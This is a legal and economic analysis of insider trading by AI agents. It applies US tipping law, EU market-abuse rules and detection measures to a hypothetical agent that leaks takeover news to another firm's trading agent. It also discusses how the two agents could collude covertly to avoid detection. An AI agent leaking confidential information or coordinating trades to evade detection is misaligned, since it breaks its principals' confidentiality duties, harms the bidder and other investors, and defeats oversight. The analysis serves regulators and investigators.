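Other critics think the test should be dropped. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Dirks*, argued that shareholders lose the same amount whatever the insider's motive. Dirks's clients had passed their losses to buyers who knew nothing of the fraud, and Secrist's good intentions did not compensate them. Pino cites two legal scholars who reach similar conclusions. Michael Guttentag calls the test an imperfect attempt to balance four aims, and Donna Nagy would find a breach whether or not the tipper benefited.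 The worry about analysts has also weakened since 2000, when the SEC adopted Regulation FD. That rule limits companies' ability to give material news to selected analysts before everyone else.

A more limited proposal fits the case of A and B closely. Merritt Fox and George Tepe, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2017, would drop the benefit requirement only when the tipper owed no duty to the traded company's shareholders, so that the case rests on the misappropriation theory alone. Whether or not the tipper is paid, someone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement breaks it by talking, and the bidder loses the exclusive use of its plans. The change wouldn't discourage useful interviews, because law firms and financial printers don't brief analysts on their clients' takeover targets.

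The Eleventh Circuit rejected this approach in *SEC v. Yun* (2003). It reasoned that prosecutors could recast nearly every classical case as misappropriation, which would leave *Dirks* with no practical effect. Fox and Tepe answer that courts could require a benefit whenever the facts fit the classical theory, however the government labels them, which seems workable. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, has avoided the question, and the Supreme Court expressly left it open in *Salman*. The Second Circuit stated in *Newman* that the elements are the same under both theories, though it didn't need to decide that on the facts. In New York, an investigator of A's message should therefore expect to have to prove a benefit.

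### What each side has to know

The Second Circuit's main account of what a tipper and tippee must know in civil cases is *SEC v. Obus* (2012). The SEC alleged that Thomas Strickland, who was working on the financing of a takeover at GE Capital, had told a college friend at a hedge fund about the deal, and that the fund bought the target's shares soon afterwards. The appeals court sent the case to trial, where a jury cleared the defendants. Under the court's opinion, the tipper must act deliberately or recklessly. As Michael and colleagues summarize it, a tipper must understand that the disclosure would violate a confidence but need not know the precise legal character of the breach. The tippee must know, or have reason to know, that the information came from a breach.

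The court illustrated recklessness with a commuter on a train. If the commuter talks too loudly on the phone and an eavesdropping stranger trades on the news, that looks like negligence, which is not enough. If the commuter knowingly has the same conversation beside a friend who is a day trader, a jury could find it reckless.

*Obus* did not list knowledge of the tipper's benefit as a separate element, so the trial judge in *Newman* refused to tell the jury that it was one. The appeals court held that this was an error, reasoning that because there is no breach without a benefit, a tippee who knows of the breach must know of the benefit too. Newman and Chiasson were three and four steps from the source at Dell, and there was no evidence that either knew what Ray had received, if anything. This was an independent reason to reverse the convictions. The government did not challenge it when it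 asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Supreme Court Pecuniary Benefit Not Required* (2016), and the Court's decision in *Salman* did not change it.

Civil cases are easier to prove, because the SEC can rely on what a tippee had reason to know. In *SEC v. Payton*, which Fox and Tepe describe, news of IBM's purchase of the software company SPSS passed from a law firm associate to a friend, then to the friend's roommate, and then to two of the roommate's colleagues at a brokerage. The two colleagues, both experienced professionals, bought SPSS shares without asking where the tip came from. The trial judge thought a jury could conclude that they had avoided asking because they expected a bad answer. Fox and Tepe doubt that such evidence would be enough in a criminal trial.

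### The elements applied to A and B

As of July 2026, there were no reported cases on insider trading by AI, and *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 student note by Manabat, found no federal statute or SEC rule on it either. A court would have to apply the ordinary elements of a tip and identify a person or firm that satisfies each one.

**Someone owed a duty.** The investment firm owes a duty because it signed the nondisclosure agreement, and the employees who worked on the financing owe one too. A cannot owe one, because the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The company that developed A's model has normally promised the bidder nothing. The agreement and the firm's list of staff cleared for the deal should show who owed the duty.

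**The disclosure broke the duty.** If an employee told A to pass on the news, the message is the employee's tip, just as an email would be, and A's instructions are the best evidence of it. If A sent the message unprompted, the firm has broken its promise, but it has not obviously deceived the bidder, and misappropriation requires deception. The SEC would have to show that somebody was reckless. An employee resembles the commuter beside the day trader if they were warned that A repeats what is in its files and still let it post in a channel that other firms' trading agents read. The evidence would be the warning, the permission settings and the name of whoever approved them. If someone else committed a violation, a developer could be liable for knowingly or recklessly aiding it, for instance by training A and B on their joint profits to encourage tipping.

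**The tipper benefited.** The firm is most likely to have benefited, because it would receive any payment or useful information. An employee might benefit through a bonus, and a developer through a fee tied to trading profits. Bank records and employment contracts can show where money went, but a favor is harder to trace.

**The tippee knew or should have known.** The tippee here is the fund, B's principal. A message that quotes a "confidential draft offer" would put any human reader on notice, but "strong buy" would not. The fund's staff may have read neither. Under the reasoning in *Payton*, the SEC would look for signs that they preferred not to know. A jury might conclude that they did if B bought ahead of four takeovers in a year and the manager either never opened its message log or set B to delete senders' names. Access records for the log could show who looked and when. A prosecutor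 in New York would also have to prove that someone at the fund actually knew of the benefit to A's side, which is hardly possible if only the software was involved.

**The tippee traded.** Order records show B's purchase and identify the fund's account. The investigator still has to connect the purchase to the message, by checking the timing and rerunning B without the message.

### Profit, returned information and gifts

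A share of the fund's profit is the simplest benefit to prove. If B had bought 100,000 shares at $40 and sold them at $52, it would have made $1.2 million, and giving a tenth of that to A's firm would have left a visible payment of $120,000. Without a payment, it's hard to see how A's firm profits from the disclosure. Any shares it already owns will rise when the bid becomes public, whether or not A tips B. If A is still buying, B's orders make A's purchases more expensive. An unpaid tip to a competitor therefore suggests that A sent it to get something else in return, or that it had no financial purpose.

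If B later sends information back to A, that fits the language of *Dirks*, which includes "reciprocal information" among the things an insider might accept in return for a tip. *Newman* discusses an earlier case in which the tipper got into an investment club that exchanged stock tips, and this helped to prove a benefit. An exchange is hard to show, because B might have sent its news to A anyway. Goyal's career advice failed as a benefit for that reason, since Ray would have received it without giving a tip. If B sent A valuable news in the week after 10 of A's 12 tips, but in only 1 of 12 other weeks, that would suggest reciprocity, unless B sent valuable news just as often to agents that had never sent it anything. An investigator with access to B could rerun it with A's earlier tips removed from its memory and count how often it still sends news to A. Powell's preference for objective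 facts helps, because the investigator does not have to establish what B "wanted".

Under the test, the tipper must still be a person or firm that benefited. If the information came back to A's firm and A traded on it, the firm has received something of value. It is uncertain whether a court would count a benefit that no employee sought or noticed. The test's objective wording favors counting it, but the test exists to reveal an improper purpose, which a firm that knew nothing would not have had.

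Whether a tip counts as a gift depends on the people behind the agents. If the owners are siblings and one of them set up the channel, *Salman* applies as usual. Two agents that run on the same model aren't relatives or friends in any sense the Court had in mind. If the owners are strangers, a prosecutor in New York could try to show an intention to benefit under *Martoma*, perhaps citing a note in which A wrote that the news would help B's client. But the opinion concerns what a human tipper intended, and the note may not show why A sent the message. On Vollmer's strict reading, the gift argument would fail because A's side received nothing.

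### When no human knew of the message

Suppose both agents can post to a data vendor's support forum. A mentions the bid there while asking for price data, B reads the post and buys, and no employee of either firm sees any of it. The US tipping claim probably fails, mainly because nobody disclosed the bid deliberately or recklessly and nobody at the fund knew where B's idea came from. The benefit is also missing, but the claim would probably fail even if B later gave A's firm news worth $200,000 in return. The bidder could sue A's firm for breach of contract, but that isn't securities fraud.

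If a second leak occurs after a supervisor has received an alert about the forum, however, leaving A's access unchanged may have been reckless. The fund's legal position changes in the same way once someone asks why B bought. An investigator should therefore establish when a human on each side first had reason to investigate.

This limits how much a change to the benefit test could do about agents. Under Fox and Tepe's proposal, the SEC would no longer have to look for a payment from B's side, but it would still need a person who knew or was reckless. Pino wants Congress to define insider trading by statute, mainly so that people can tell in advance what is illegal. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2019, but it kept a benefit requirement for tips in breach of a duty, and the Senate did not vote on it. Manabat focuses on firms, arguing that AI systems lack the moral restraint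 and fear of punishment that hold back human employees, and that ordinary IT policies don't allow for behavior that emerges as a model develops. He recommends that brokers and advisers adopt insider trading policies specifically for AI. That would not make anyone liable for an unprompted tip, though it would give regulators something to measure a firm against. Poelzig and Dittrich's argument that an agent's trades belong to its user deals more directly with the lack of a person who knew or was reckless.

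### Routes that need no proof of benefit

**EU unlawful disclosure.** Article 10 of the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone who has inside information from disclosing it, except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone benefited or traded. In *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), decided under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception applies only if the disclosure is closely linked to the job and strictly necessary for it. A's firm could hardly claim that its work required telling a competitor's trading agent about the bid. Passing on another person's recommendation also counts as unlawful disclosure if the person passing it on knows, or ought to know, that it is based on inside information.

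The difficulty is again that A and B are not persons, so a court would have to treat A's message as a disclosure by one principal to the other. That would be a natural but new extension of Poelzig and Dittrich's argument about possession. As with insider dealing, the regulator must also show that an outsider knew or ought to have known that they held inside information. EU law obliges member states to impose criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases, so an unprompted message would more likely lead to a fine.

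The SEC's separate rule on tender offers, Rule 14e-3, makes traders liable if they knew or had reason to know that their information was nonpublic and came, directly or indirectly, from the bidder, the target or people working for them. The rule also bars tipping when it is reasonably foreseeable that an illegal trade will follow. Neither part requires the tipper to have received a personal benefit.

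The rule can therefore apply to both A's message and B's purchase if the bidder offers $52 directly to shareholders, but not if the companies agree on a merger and put it to a shareholder vote, even though the news is worth just as much. The rule also gives firms a defense if the individuals who made the investment decision did not know the information and the firm had reasonable policies to keep it from them. When B decides alone, no individual makes the decision, so it's unclear whether the fund could use the defense.

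In 2002 Congress enacted a criminal securities fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1348. It punishes anyone who knowingly carries out a scheme to defraud in connection with the securities of a public company, and its text doesn't mention a personal benefit. Prosecutors used it against David Blaszczak, a consultant who learned Medicare payment rates in advance from a government employee and passed them to a hedge fund. The judge told the jury to require a personal benefit for the traditional securities fraud charges but not for the section 1348 charges. The jury acquitted on the traditional charges and convicted on several of the section 1348 charges. In 2019 the Second Circuit agreed that prosecutors need not prove a personal benefit under section 1348.

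That ruling is no longer binding, because the Supreme Court vacated it in 2021 and told the Second Circuit to reconsider in light of a newer decision on what counts as property. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that a government agency's unpublished plans to change payment rates were not property that a person could obtain by fraud. It set the fraud convictions aside without deciding again whether prosecutors must prove a benefit. The argument that a bidder's secret plans are property is stronger, because the Supreme Court had already treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). But only federal prosecutors can use the statute, and they would have to prove that a person knowingly took part in a scheme.

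**Futures and swaps.** Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would apply if A belonged to an energy broker and told B about a customer's large upcoming order for oil futures. The rule prohibits intentional or reckless deception, and the CFTC has used it against people who misuse information in breach of a duty. Its text does not require the tipper to benefit. However, the CFTC modeled the rule on the SEC's antifraud rule and said when adopting it that the agency would be "guided, but not controlled" by the case law on the SEC's rule. A defendant can therefore argue that *Dirks* applies, and the question remains unsettled. Commodity markets also allow more trading on private knowledge than securities markets do. An oil producer may hedge using its own unpublished production figures and may generally share them with another trader.

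**A firm's duty to prevent misuse.** Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires the same of investment advisers. Michael and colleagues think these provisions may pose a more direct risk to firms that use AI than an insider trading charge, since the SEC can act even if nobody traded. A case would depend on whether the firm's controls were reasonable when misuse was foreseeable. They suggest that firms separate restricted data, limit which models can reach it and keep outputs where compliance staff can review them.

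This is the most promising US legal route for an unprompted exchange between agents. It can apply to A's firm, for letting the bid reach an agent that could post outside the firm, and perhaps to B's fund manager, for letting B trade on unchecked messages from strangers. But a single leak doesn't prove that controls were unreasonable. Courts judge reasonableness partly by what other firms do, and industry practice for AI is still forming. The duty also doesn't cover private customers who run their own agents, the companies that develop the models, or any business that is neither a broker nor an adviser.

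In the table, an unprompted exchange means that no person told the agents to share information or knew that they had.

| Route | What the authorities must prove | Does an unprompted exchange fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| US tipping law (SEC Rule 10b-5) | A duty, a deliberate or reckless breach, a benefit to the tipper, a tippee who knew or should have known, and a trade | Probably not, because no person has the required state of mind |
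| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 10 | Possession of inside information and disclosure outside the normal course of a job; outsiders must also have known or had reason to know what they held | Possibly, if a court treats the agent's message as its principal's disclosure |
| SEC Rule 14e-3 | Substantial steps towards a tender offer, and a trader who knew or had reason to know the source of the nonpublic information; for a tip, a foreseeable illegal trade | Probably not, unless someone had reason to know |
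| 18 U.S.C. 1348 | A person who knowingly carried out a scheme to defraud someone of property | No |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intentional or reckless deception involving futures, swaps or commodities; courts have not settled whether a tip requires a benefit | Probably not |
| Exchange Act section 15(g) and Advisers Act section 204A | A broker or adviser that lacked reasonable policies against misuse or failed to enforce them | Yes, if weak controls allowed it |

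## Informed trading: the traces it leaves in prices and orders

Even if an investigator has no messages from A or B and does not yet suspect either, every trade leaves a record of prices and orders. Since the 1980s, economists have used such records to estimate how much informed trading a stock attracts. Most of their measures come from theories of how an insider should trade, but several fail when tested on trades by people known to have had private information.

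### One insider in Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders and take the other side. Competition keeps their average profit at zero, so they set the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that sum.

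Suppose everyone expects the share to be worth $40, and its true value varies around $40 with variance S. The noise traders' combined order averages zero and has standard deviation u. Market makers raise the price by λ (lambda), called the price impact, for each unit of net buying.

The insider moves first. If the share is worth d dollars more than $40 and the insider buys x units, the average price paid is $40 + λx, so the expected profit is (d − λx)x. Buying more raises the price of every unit, so the expected profit peaks at x = d/(2λ). The insider's trading intensity, the units bought per dollar of mispricing, is therefore β = 1/(2λ).

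Market makers then have to decide how much a given amount of net buying tells them. The best estimate comes from dividing the covariance of value and order flow by the variance of order flow:

λ = βS / (β²S + u²)

The insider's choice depends on λ and the market makers' choice depends on β, so in equilibrium both equations must hold. Substituting the first into the second gives

β = u/√S and λ = √S/(2u)

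Price impact rises with how much the insider may know (S) and falls with the amount of random trading that can hide the insider's orders (u). The insider's expected profit is u√S/2.

If S = u = 1, with value in dollars and quantities in thousands of shares, then β is 1 and λ is 0.5. If the share is really worth $42, the insider buys 2,000 shares, pays $41 a share on average and makes $2,000. Averaged over all the values the share might have, the profit is 0.50, or $500.

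In Kyle's model, the price after trading reflects exactly half of what the insider knew, whatever the level of noise. If the noise doubles, the insider trades and earns twice as much, because the noise traders provide what Kyle calls camouflage.

Kyle also modeled trading over many rounds, in which the insider buys gradually. When the rounds are very frequent, λ stays constant, and the price incorporates the insider's information at a steady rate until it reflects all of it at the close.

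### Two insiders, competing or coordinated

Suppose N traders all know the true value. Each one allows for its own effect on the price but takes the others' orders as given, so each trades with intensity 1/((N + 1)λ). Repeating the market makers' calculation gives

λ = √N·√S / ((N + 1)u) and total profit = u√S·√N / (N + 1)

If two traders instead act as one, they choose the total order that a single insider would choose and split it between them. Banerjee and Malikov (2025) model perfect collusion this way in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*. With S = u = 1, the three cases compare as follows.

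| Who knows the value | Total order per dollar of mispricing | Price impact (λ) | Total profit | Share of the information in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | one half |
| Two who compete | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | two thirds |
| Two who trade as one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | one half |

The first and last rows are identical. A coordinated pair looks exactly like a single insider in total order flow, so no statistic computed from prices and total orders can tell them apart, however much data it uses. To find the second trader, an investigator needs records that show which account sent each order.

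A competing pair differs from a single insider, but the difference is hard to see in any one episode. When the share is worth $42, the price rises on average to $41.33 if the two compete and to $41 if they coordinate. Random orders typically move it by about 50 cents either way, which is more than the 33-cent gap. The price impact, λ, is slightly lower with two competing insiders than with one, because they trade so heavily that each share they buy carries less information, so a low λ doesn't show that insiders are absent.

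The figures also bear on the motives for sharing and coordinating. A earns 0.50 if it alone has the secret, 0.24 if it tips B and the two compete, and 0.25 if they coordinate and split the profit, so the tip costs A about half its profit either way. Coordinating adds only 6% to what two traders would earn by competing, but it adds 74% for ten traders, because ten competing insiders make only 0.29 between them.

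Trading speed might be better evidence of coordination than the size of the price move. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009), a textbook chapter, reviews versions of Kyle's model with many rounds and several insiders. When the insiders all have the same information, they race to trade on it, and the price reflects it almost at once as trading becomes continuous. A coordinated pair would instead buy slowly. So if two agents demonstrably held the same secret and neither hurried, that would be a reason to suspect coordination. But the race depends on their having the same information. Traders with different pieces of information can also trade slowly, in a waiting game where each hopes to learn something from the other's orders.

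High profits are a less reliable sign of collusion than they seem. In Banerjee and Malikov's model, coordinated traders can earn less than competing ones, because market makers know how much random trading there is on a given day and the informed traders don't. If the variance of random trading is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, their formulas give a coordinated pair a profit of 0.33 and a competing pair 0.38. Both pairs trade less because their orders would move the price sharply in a thin market. The coordinated pair cuts back more because it accounts for the harm to both members, and in a thin market its smaller orders reveal more per share. Banerjee and Malikov conclude that regulators shouldn't treat profit as the main measure of collusion. They extend the warning to simulations such as the one in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and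 Ji, 2025), where learning agents trade in a version of Kyle's market.

### Estimating the informed share of orders

λ can be estimated by regressing price changes on net buying. A second family of measures ignores prices and counts orders. The best known is the probability of informed trading (PIN), which David Easley, Maureen O'Hara and co-authors developed in the 1990s.

PIN rests on a simple picture of a trading day. With probability *a*, some traders have private news that day, and they send *m* extra orders on average, all buys or all sells. Everyone else sends *e* buys and *e* sells on average, every day. The informed share of all orders is then

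PIN = a·m / (a·m + 2e)

Suppose *a* = 0.4, *m* = 50 and *e* = 40. A day without private news brings about 40 buys and 40 sells. A day with good news brings about 90 buys and 40 sells, and a day with bad news about 40 buys and 90 sells. PIN is 20/(20 + 80) = 0.20, so one order in five is informed on average. A researcher doesn't know which days had private news, so they choose the values of *a*, *m* and *e* that make the observed daily counts most likely.

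PIN describes a stock over weeks or months and can't identify an informed order or trader. It also counts any lopsided day as evidence of private news, but a pension fund that splits one large purchase into 50 small orders produces the same 90 buys and 40 sells. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) cites an early finding that PIN is lower for heavily traded stocks, which fits the theory. However, Duarte, Hu and Young list several studies that cast doubt on the measure because its estimates tend to be lowest when private information should be most plentiful.

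*Is information risk priced* explains that PIN also became difficult to estimate once high-frequency traders began placing huge numbers of orders. Easley, O'Hara and Marcos López de Prado responded in 2012 with a successor, VPIN, which divides trading into buckets of equal volume rather than equal time. If a bucket of 10,000 shares contains 7,000 bought and 3,000 sold, its imbalance is 4,000/10,000, or 0.40. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets. Buckets fill faster when trading is heavy, so the measure updates more often then.

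*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reports that Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that VPIN's power to forecast came largely from its correlation with trading intensity, a finding Easley and co-authors dispute. Even if VPIN works as intended, a market maker can use it to tell when orders are dangerous to trade against and set prices accordingly, but a regulator could not tell from it whether the danger came from a leak, a good analyst or a pension fund that needed to trade quickly.

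### Abnormal returns and option volume

In an event study, a researcher starts from a known announcement and examines the stock's earlier returns. The researcher estimates the return expected from how the stock normally moves with the market, then subtracts it from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a stock that usually tracks the market rises 2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is 1.5%. Adding up the abnormal returns over the ten days before a takeover announcement gives the run-up. In Kyle's model with one round of trading, a single insider would on average cause a run-up equal to half the eventual price change.

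Options can make the same knowledge far more profitable. Suppose the right to buy a share at $45 costs 50 cents while the share trades at $40. Someone who knows of the $52 bid could put $10,000 into shares and make $3,000, or put it into these options and make $130,000. Researchers therefore also look for unusual option volume, especially relative to share volume.

A price run-up before an announcement shows that somebody traded as if they knew the news, but they may not have learned it from a leak. In *Informed Trading under the Microscope*, Ha, Hu and Tang (2025) built a measure of daily hedge fund trades in US stocks from 1993 to 2022. The funds' trades before corporate events and news predicted the abnormal returns that followed, while other institutions' trades did not. The paper also found that the funds increasingly used data such as satellite images, so some of this foresight came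 from lawful research. An event study can't distinguish such research from a leak. It also needs an announcement to work back from, so it can't detect a leak while the trading is still going on.

### Trying the measures on known insiders

Testing these measures requires trades that are known to be informed, and researchers have found two good sources. One is Schedule 13D, a form that US rules require from investors who acquire more than 5% of a company and want to influence its management. The form lists their trades over the previous 60 days. These activists trade legally on valuable information that the market lacks, namely that they are about to intervene.

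Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used these filings to test whether standard measures of informed trading rise when activists buy. The sample in an earlier version, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), has 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010, selected by hand from 9,580. The average activist made $1.13 million on a $30 million stake. Shares beat the market by about 6% from ten days before the filing to one day after it, and only half of that gain came in the last three days.

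The measures wrongly indicated less informed trading on days when activists bought. Measured price impact was almost 30% below its average on those days. Yakov Amihud's widely used measure of illiquidity, which compares the size of price moves with the dollars traded, fell by more than 45%, and PIN was also lower. Yet prices rose on the same days, so the activists' buying had an effect that the measures did not capture.

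The second source is prosecutions. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) covers 5,058 trades in 615 companies, taken from 453 insider trading cases that the SEC filed between 2001 and 2015. When the news was good, buying at the open on the day of an insider's first trade and selling after the news came out would have returned over 40%, within about seven days on average. On the days they traded, insiders accounted for more than 10% of the stock volume and more than 30% of the option volume.

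Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared days when insiders were trading with a period 21 to 35 trading days earlier, after adjusting for what happened to similar companies. Six of nine stock market measures changed significantly, but only the day's price range changed in the direction theory predicts. Seven of eight options measures changed, and more of them in the expected direction, including volume and the volatility implied by option prices. The ratio of option volume to stock volume was among the most reliable signs of insider trading. In the final version, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) report that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 10% narrower in stocks and 20% narrower in options when insiders were trading.

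Prosecuted insiders may not be typical, since an insider who disturbs the market is more likely to get caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta checked for this bias by looking at cases that began with a paid whistleblower instead of odd market data, and found much the same pattern. That result reduces the concern, but it is little evidence about insiders nobody reported.

Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, studied 410 episodes of illegal trading in 312 companies and paid closer attention to timing. Someone who learns of a bid two days before the announcement has little choice about when to buy. For such urgent trades, the measures of informed trading moved as theory predicts. A one-standard-deviation rise in the gap between buying and selling prices went with a 26% increase in the likelihood of insider trading that day. If an insider traded on 5% of days,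 a 26% increase would raise that likelihood to only 6.3%.

Only two measures passed all of Ahern's checks, including a check for the effect of how regulators had found the cases. They were the size of the imbalance between buying and selling, and negative autocorrelation in order flow, which is a tendency for buying and selling to alternate. None of the measures detected anything when the information stayed secret for a long time. Ahern left options out of the comparison, partly on the ground that sophisticated insiders avoid them. The SEC has treated purchases of cheap, short-dated options as strong evidence of guilt.

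### Why the market looks calm

Collin-Dufresne and Fos give two reasons for the failures. First, informed traders choose to trade when the market is liquid. Suppose an activist wants 100,000 shares and waits for a day when an index fund is selling two million. The large supply of shares keeps measured price impact low that day, and it is also why the activist buys then. This can't happen in Kyle's original model, which holds the amount of noise trading fixed. *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) extends the model to let liquidity change over time.

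Second, informed traders use limit orders, which wait at a stated price. Instead of paying $40.02 at once, an activist can bid $40.00 and wait for an impatient seller. Standard methods label each trade as a buy or a sale according to which side was impatient, so they record the activist's purchase as a sale. This undermines any measure built from counts of buys and sells.

The timing explanation is probably incomplete. In an early version, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2016) found a median of three days between receiving a tip and trading on it, which leaves little time to wait for a good moment. Illiquidity was still low when insiders traded on short-lived information. In the 2017 version, they traced that pattern mainly to small stocks, and in the final version they concluded that insiders do pick days with heavy uninformed volume. They also pointed to limit orders and to market makers' uncertainty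 about whether there is any private news.

Some informed traders are much less discreet. *Insider Trading Under the Microscope* (2019) examined every order from a group of company insiders. When they had valuable information, they usually placed large orders for immediate execution, and prices adjusted quickly. Competition was one reason. Baruch, Panayides and Venkataraman, in *Informed Trading before Unscheduled Corporate Events*, describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. All the informed traders would get better prices with patient limit orders, but each fears that another will buy first, so they all pay more to trade immediately. If they are unsure whether anyone else is informed, they may still use limit orders.

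If A and B know of each other and compete, they should trade quickly and leave the kind of trace that Ahern's imbalance measure can detect. If they coordinate, they can wait for liquid moments and use limit orders, as a lone insider would. Covert coordination therefore makes their trading harder to detect as well as more profitable. Waiting should also be easier for software that watches the order book all day than for a person.

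Enforcement also changes the traces insiders leave. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) used 530 SEC investigations and found that insiders who faced higher expected penalties traded earlier and less aggressively, and saved their trades for the most valuable tips. A detector trained on older cases may therefore rely on habits that insiders have since dropped.

### Learned measures and recent work

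If informed traders hide in busy markets, a measure based on one quantity at a time will miss them. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine learning method on a class of known informed trades to find which combinations of quantities mattered. For example, heavy volume might be a weak sign of informed trading when prices are volatile but a strong one when they are stable. The measure rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news, and Bogousslavsky and colleagues attribute its success to such interactions between volume, volatility and informed trading.

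This is the most promising of the market-wide measures because it is derived from how informed people actually trade, not from the assumption that they raise λ. It still gives only one number per stock per day. Its *Data* page covers January 1993 to July 2019 and recommends the measure for tracking changes within a single stock over time. A high reading on the day A and B bought would justify pulling the account records, but the reading would be equally high if A had bought alone.

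Classifiers of individual trades have achieved high accuracy in research. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, identified unlawful trades with 97% accuracy. Accuracy on a research sample is a poor guide to how useful a classifier would be across a whole market, where nearly all trades are lawful. Suppose one trade in 10,000 is unlawful and the classifier mislabels 3% of both unlawful and lawful trades. Among a million trades, it would flag 97 of the 100 unlawful ones and about 30,000 lawful ones.

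The 2026 papers differ in how carefully they treat innocent explanations. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* compares its measure of one-sided trading with a randomized benchmark, and treats the result as an upper limit on informed trading because split orders also look one-sided. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a score for leaks in prediction markets, where people bet on events, takes it as established that informed trading shows up in order-book data in real time. That is hard to accept for stocks, given the evidence from activist investors and prosecuted insiders.

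Language model agents may not put their information into prices. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had groups of three agents trade a contract that paid 1 or 0, after giving them private clues that together always determined the answer. Across 1,772 markets, the median price implied a probability for the right answer of nearly 1 in the two easier settings, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. Newer models tested in April did better, except in the hardest setting.

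Galanis also let some groups post public comments, which made no significant difference to the price's accuracy. The agents mostly didn't share their clues, so the result may not apply to two agents that want to help each other. But it suggests that an investigator can't infer from an accurate price that the agents were communicating.

Many prediction markets run on public blockchains that show every account's trades, which has also encouraged researchers to examine individual accounts instead of totals. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compares the methods. One flags accounts that perform too well for luck to explain, but it requires a record of at least ten events, so it misses anyone who uses a single tip. Another flags new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then stop trading, as a person might who opened an account to exploit one secret. This second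 method would miss B if B trades hundreds of stocks a week for its fund, because the tipped purchase would be one order among thousands.

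## A link between traders: telling a shared secret from a common source

Total orders in Kyle's model don't distinguish a coordinated pair from a single insider, so finding a second trader requires comparing the orders from A's account directly with those from B's.

A link between two traders is a dependence between their actions that their lawful common sources do not explain. Dependence means that knowing what one trader did helps predict what the other did. Usually the two buy together, but an agent that stays out of the market whenever another one buys is also dependent on it. A link isn't necessarily illegal, since two funds may be free to tell each other their plans.

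Because of the word "lawful," this definition also links trades by people who share a source that none of them can lawfully trade on. In August 2025 the SEC (2025) sued Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, who had worked for a company that helps others make public filings. The agency alleges that they traded on clients' unannounced news at least 13 times in about six months and made over $2 million. If both could read the clients' files, neither had to tip the other, but their trades would still be linked under this definition.

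### When two agents' orders match

Suppose A and B research a company separately. The company's true value varies around the market price with variance 1. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus an error of its own, also with variance 1, and each agent trades in proportion to its estimate. The true value is all that the two estimates have in common, so the correlation between the agents' orders is

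shared variance / total variance = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Two agents with no contact therefore place quite similar orders, because both are partly right. If they pool their estimates and both trade on the average, their orders are identical and the correlation is 1. The correlation is also 1 if both buy the same estimate from a data vendor, or if both run on one model that turns the same public data into the same estimate.

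Accuracy may not reveal whether two agents pooled their information or bought the same estimate from a vendor. Averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error, so the pooled estimate has an error variance of 0.5, half that of either agent's alone. But a good vendor could also sell an estimate with an error variance of 0.5. In this example, its customers would trade exactly as the pooling agents do, and no statistic computed from the two agents' orders and the company's eventual value could distinguish the two cases.

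Once the true value is known, an analyst can at least subtract it from each agent's estimate and compare the errors. The table adds two cases. In the first, a one-way tip, A trades on its own estimate and B trades on the average of A's estimate and its own. In the second, a shared model causes half of each agent's error variance.

| What A and B do | Correlation of their orders | Correlation of their errors |
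|---|---|---|
| Research separately | 0.50 | 0 |
| Research separately on the same model | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A tips B | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Pool their estimates | 1 | 1 |
| Buy one vendor's estimate | 1 | 1 |

Comparing errors clears the two independent researchers, but not the vendor's customers. It also does little to distinguish a tip from a shared model. If the model caused 70% of the error variance instead of 50%, the second and third rows would be nearly the same.

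The definition of a link requires the analyst to remove the effect of every lawful common source, which is difficult. Suppose A and B each add their own research to the same vendor's feed, and the errors in the feed and in each agent's research all have variance 1. After the analyst removes the part of each agent's orders that the feed predicts, the remaining parts still have a correlation of 0.33, because each agent's research is partly right about the value. The correlation falls to zero only when the analyst removes the effect of the true value as well. The analyst also can't remove the effect of a source they don't know about, so an overlooked newsletter that both agents read would look like a link.

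### How alike copies of one model trade

There is little direct evidence on how much a shared model matters. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets in which 20 copies of the same language model traded a share over 30 periods without exchanging messages. The share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability and cash earned 5%, so the share was always worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. The copies' trading strategies varied less than those of human traders in the same experiment, judging by the spread in their final portfolio values.

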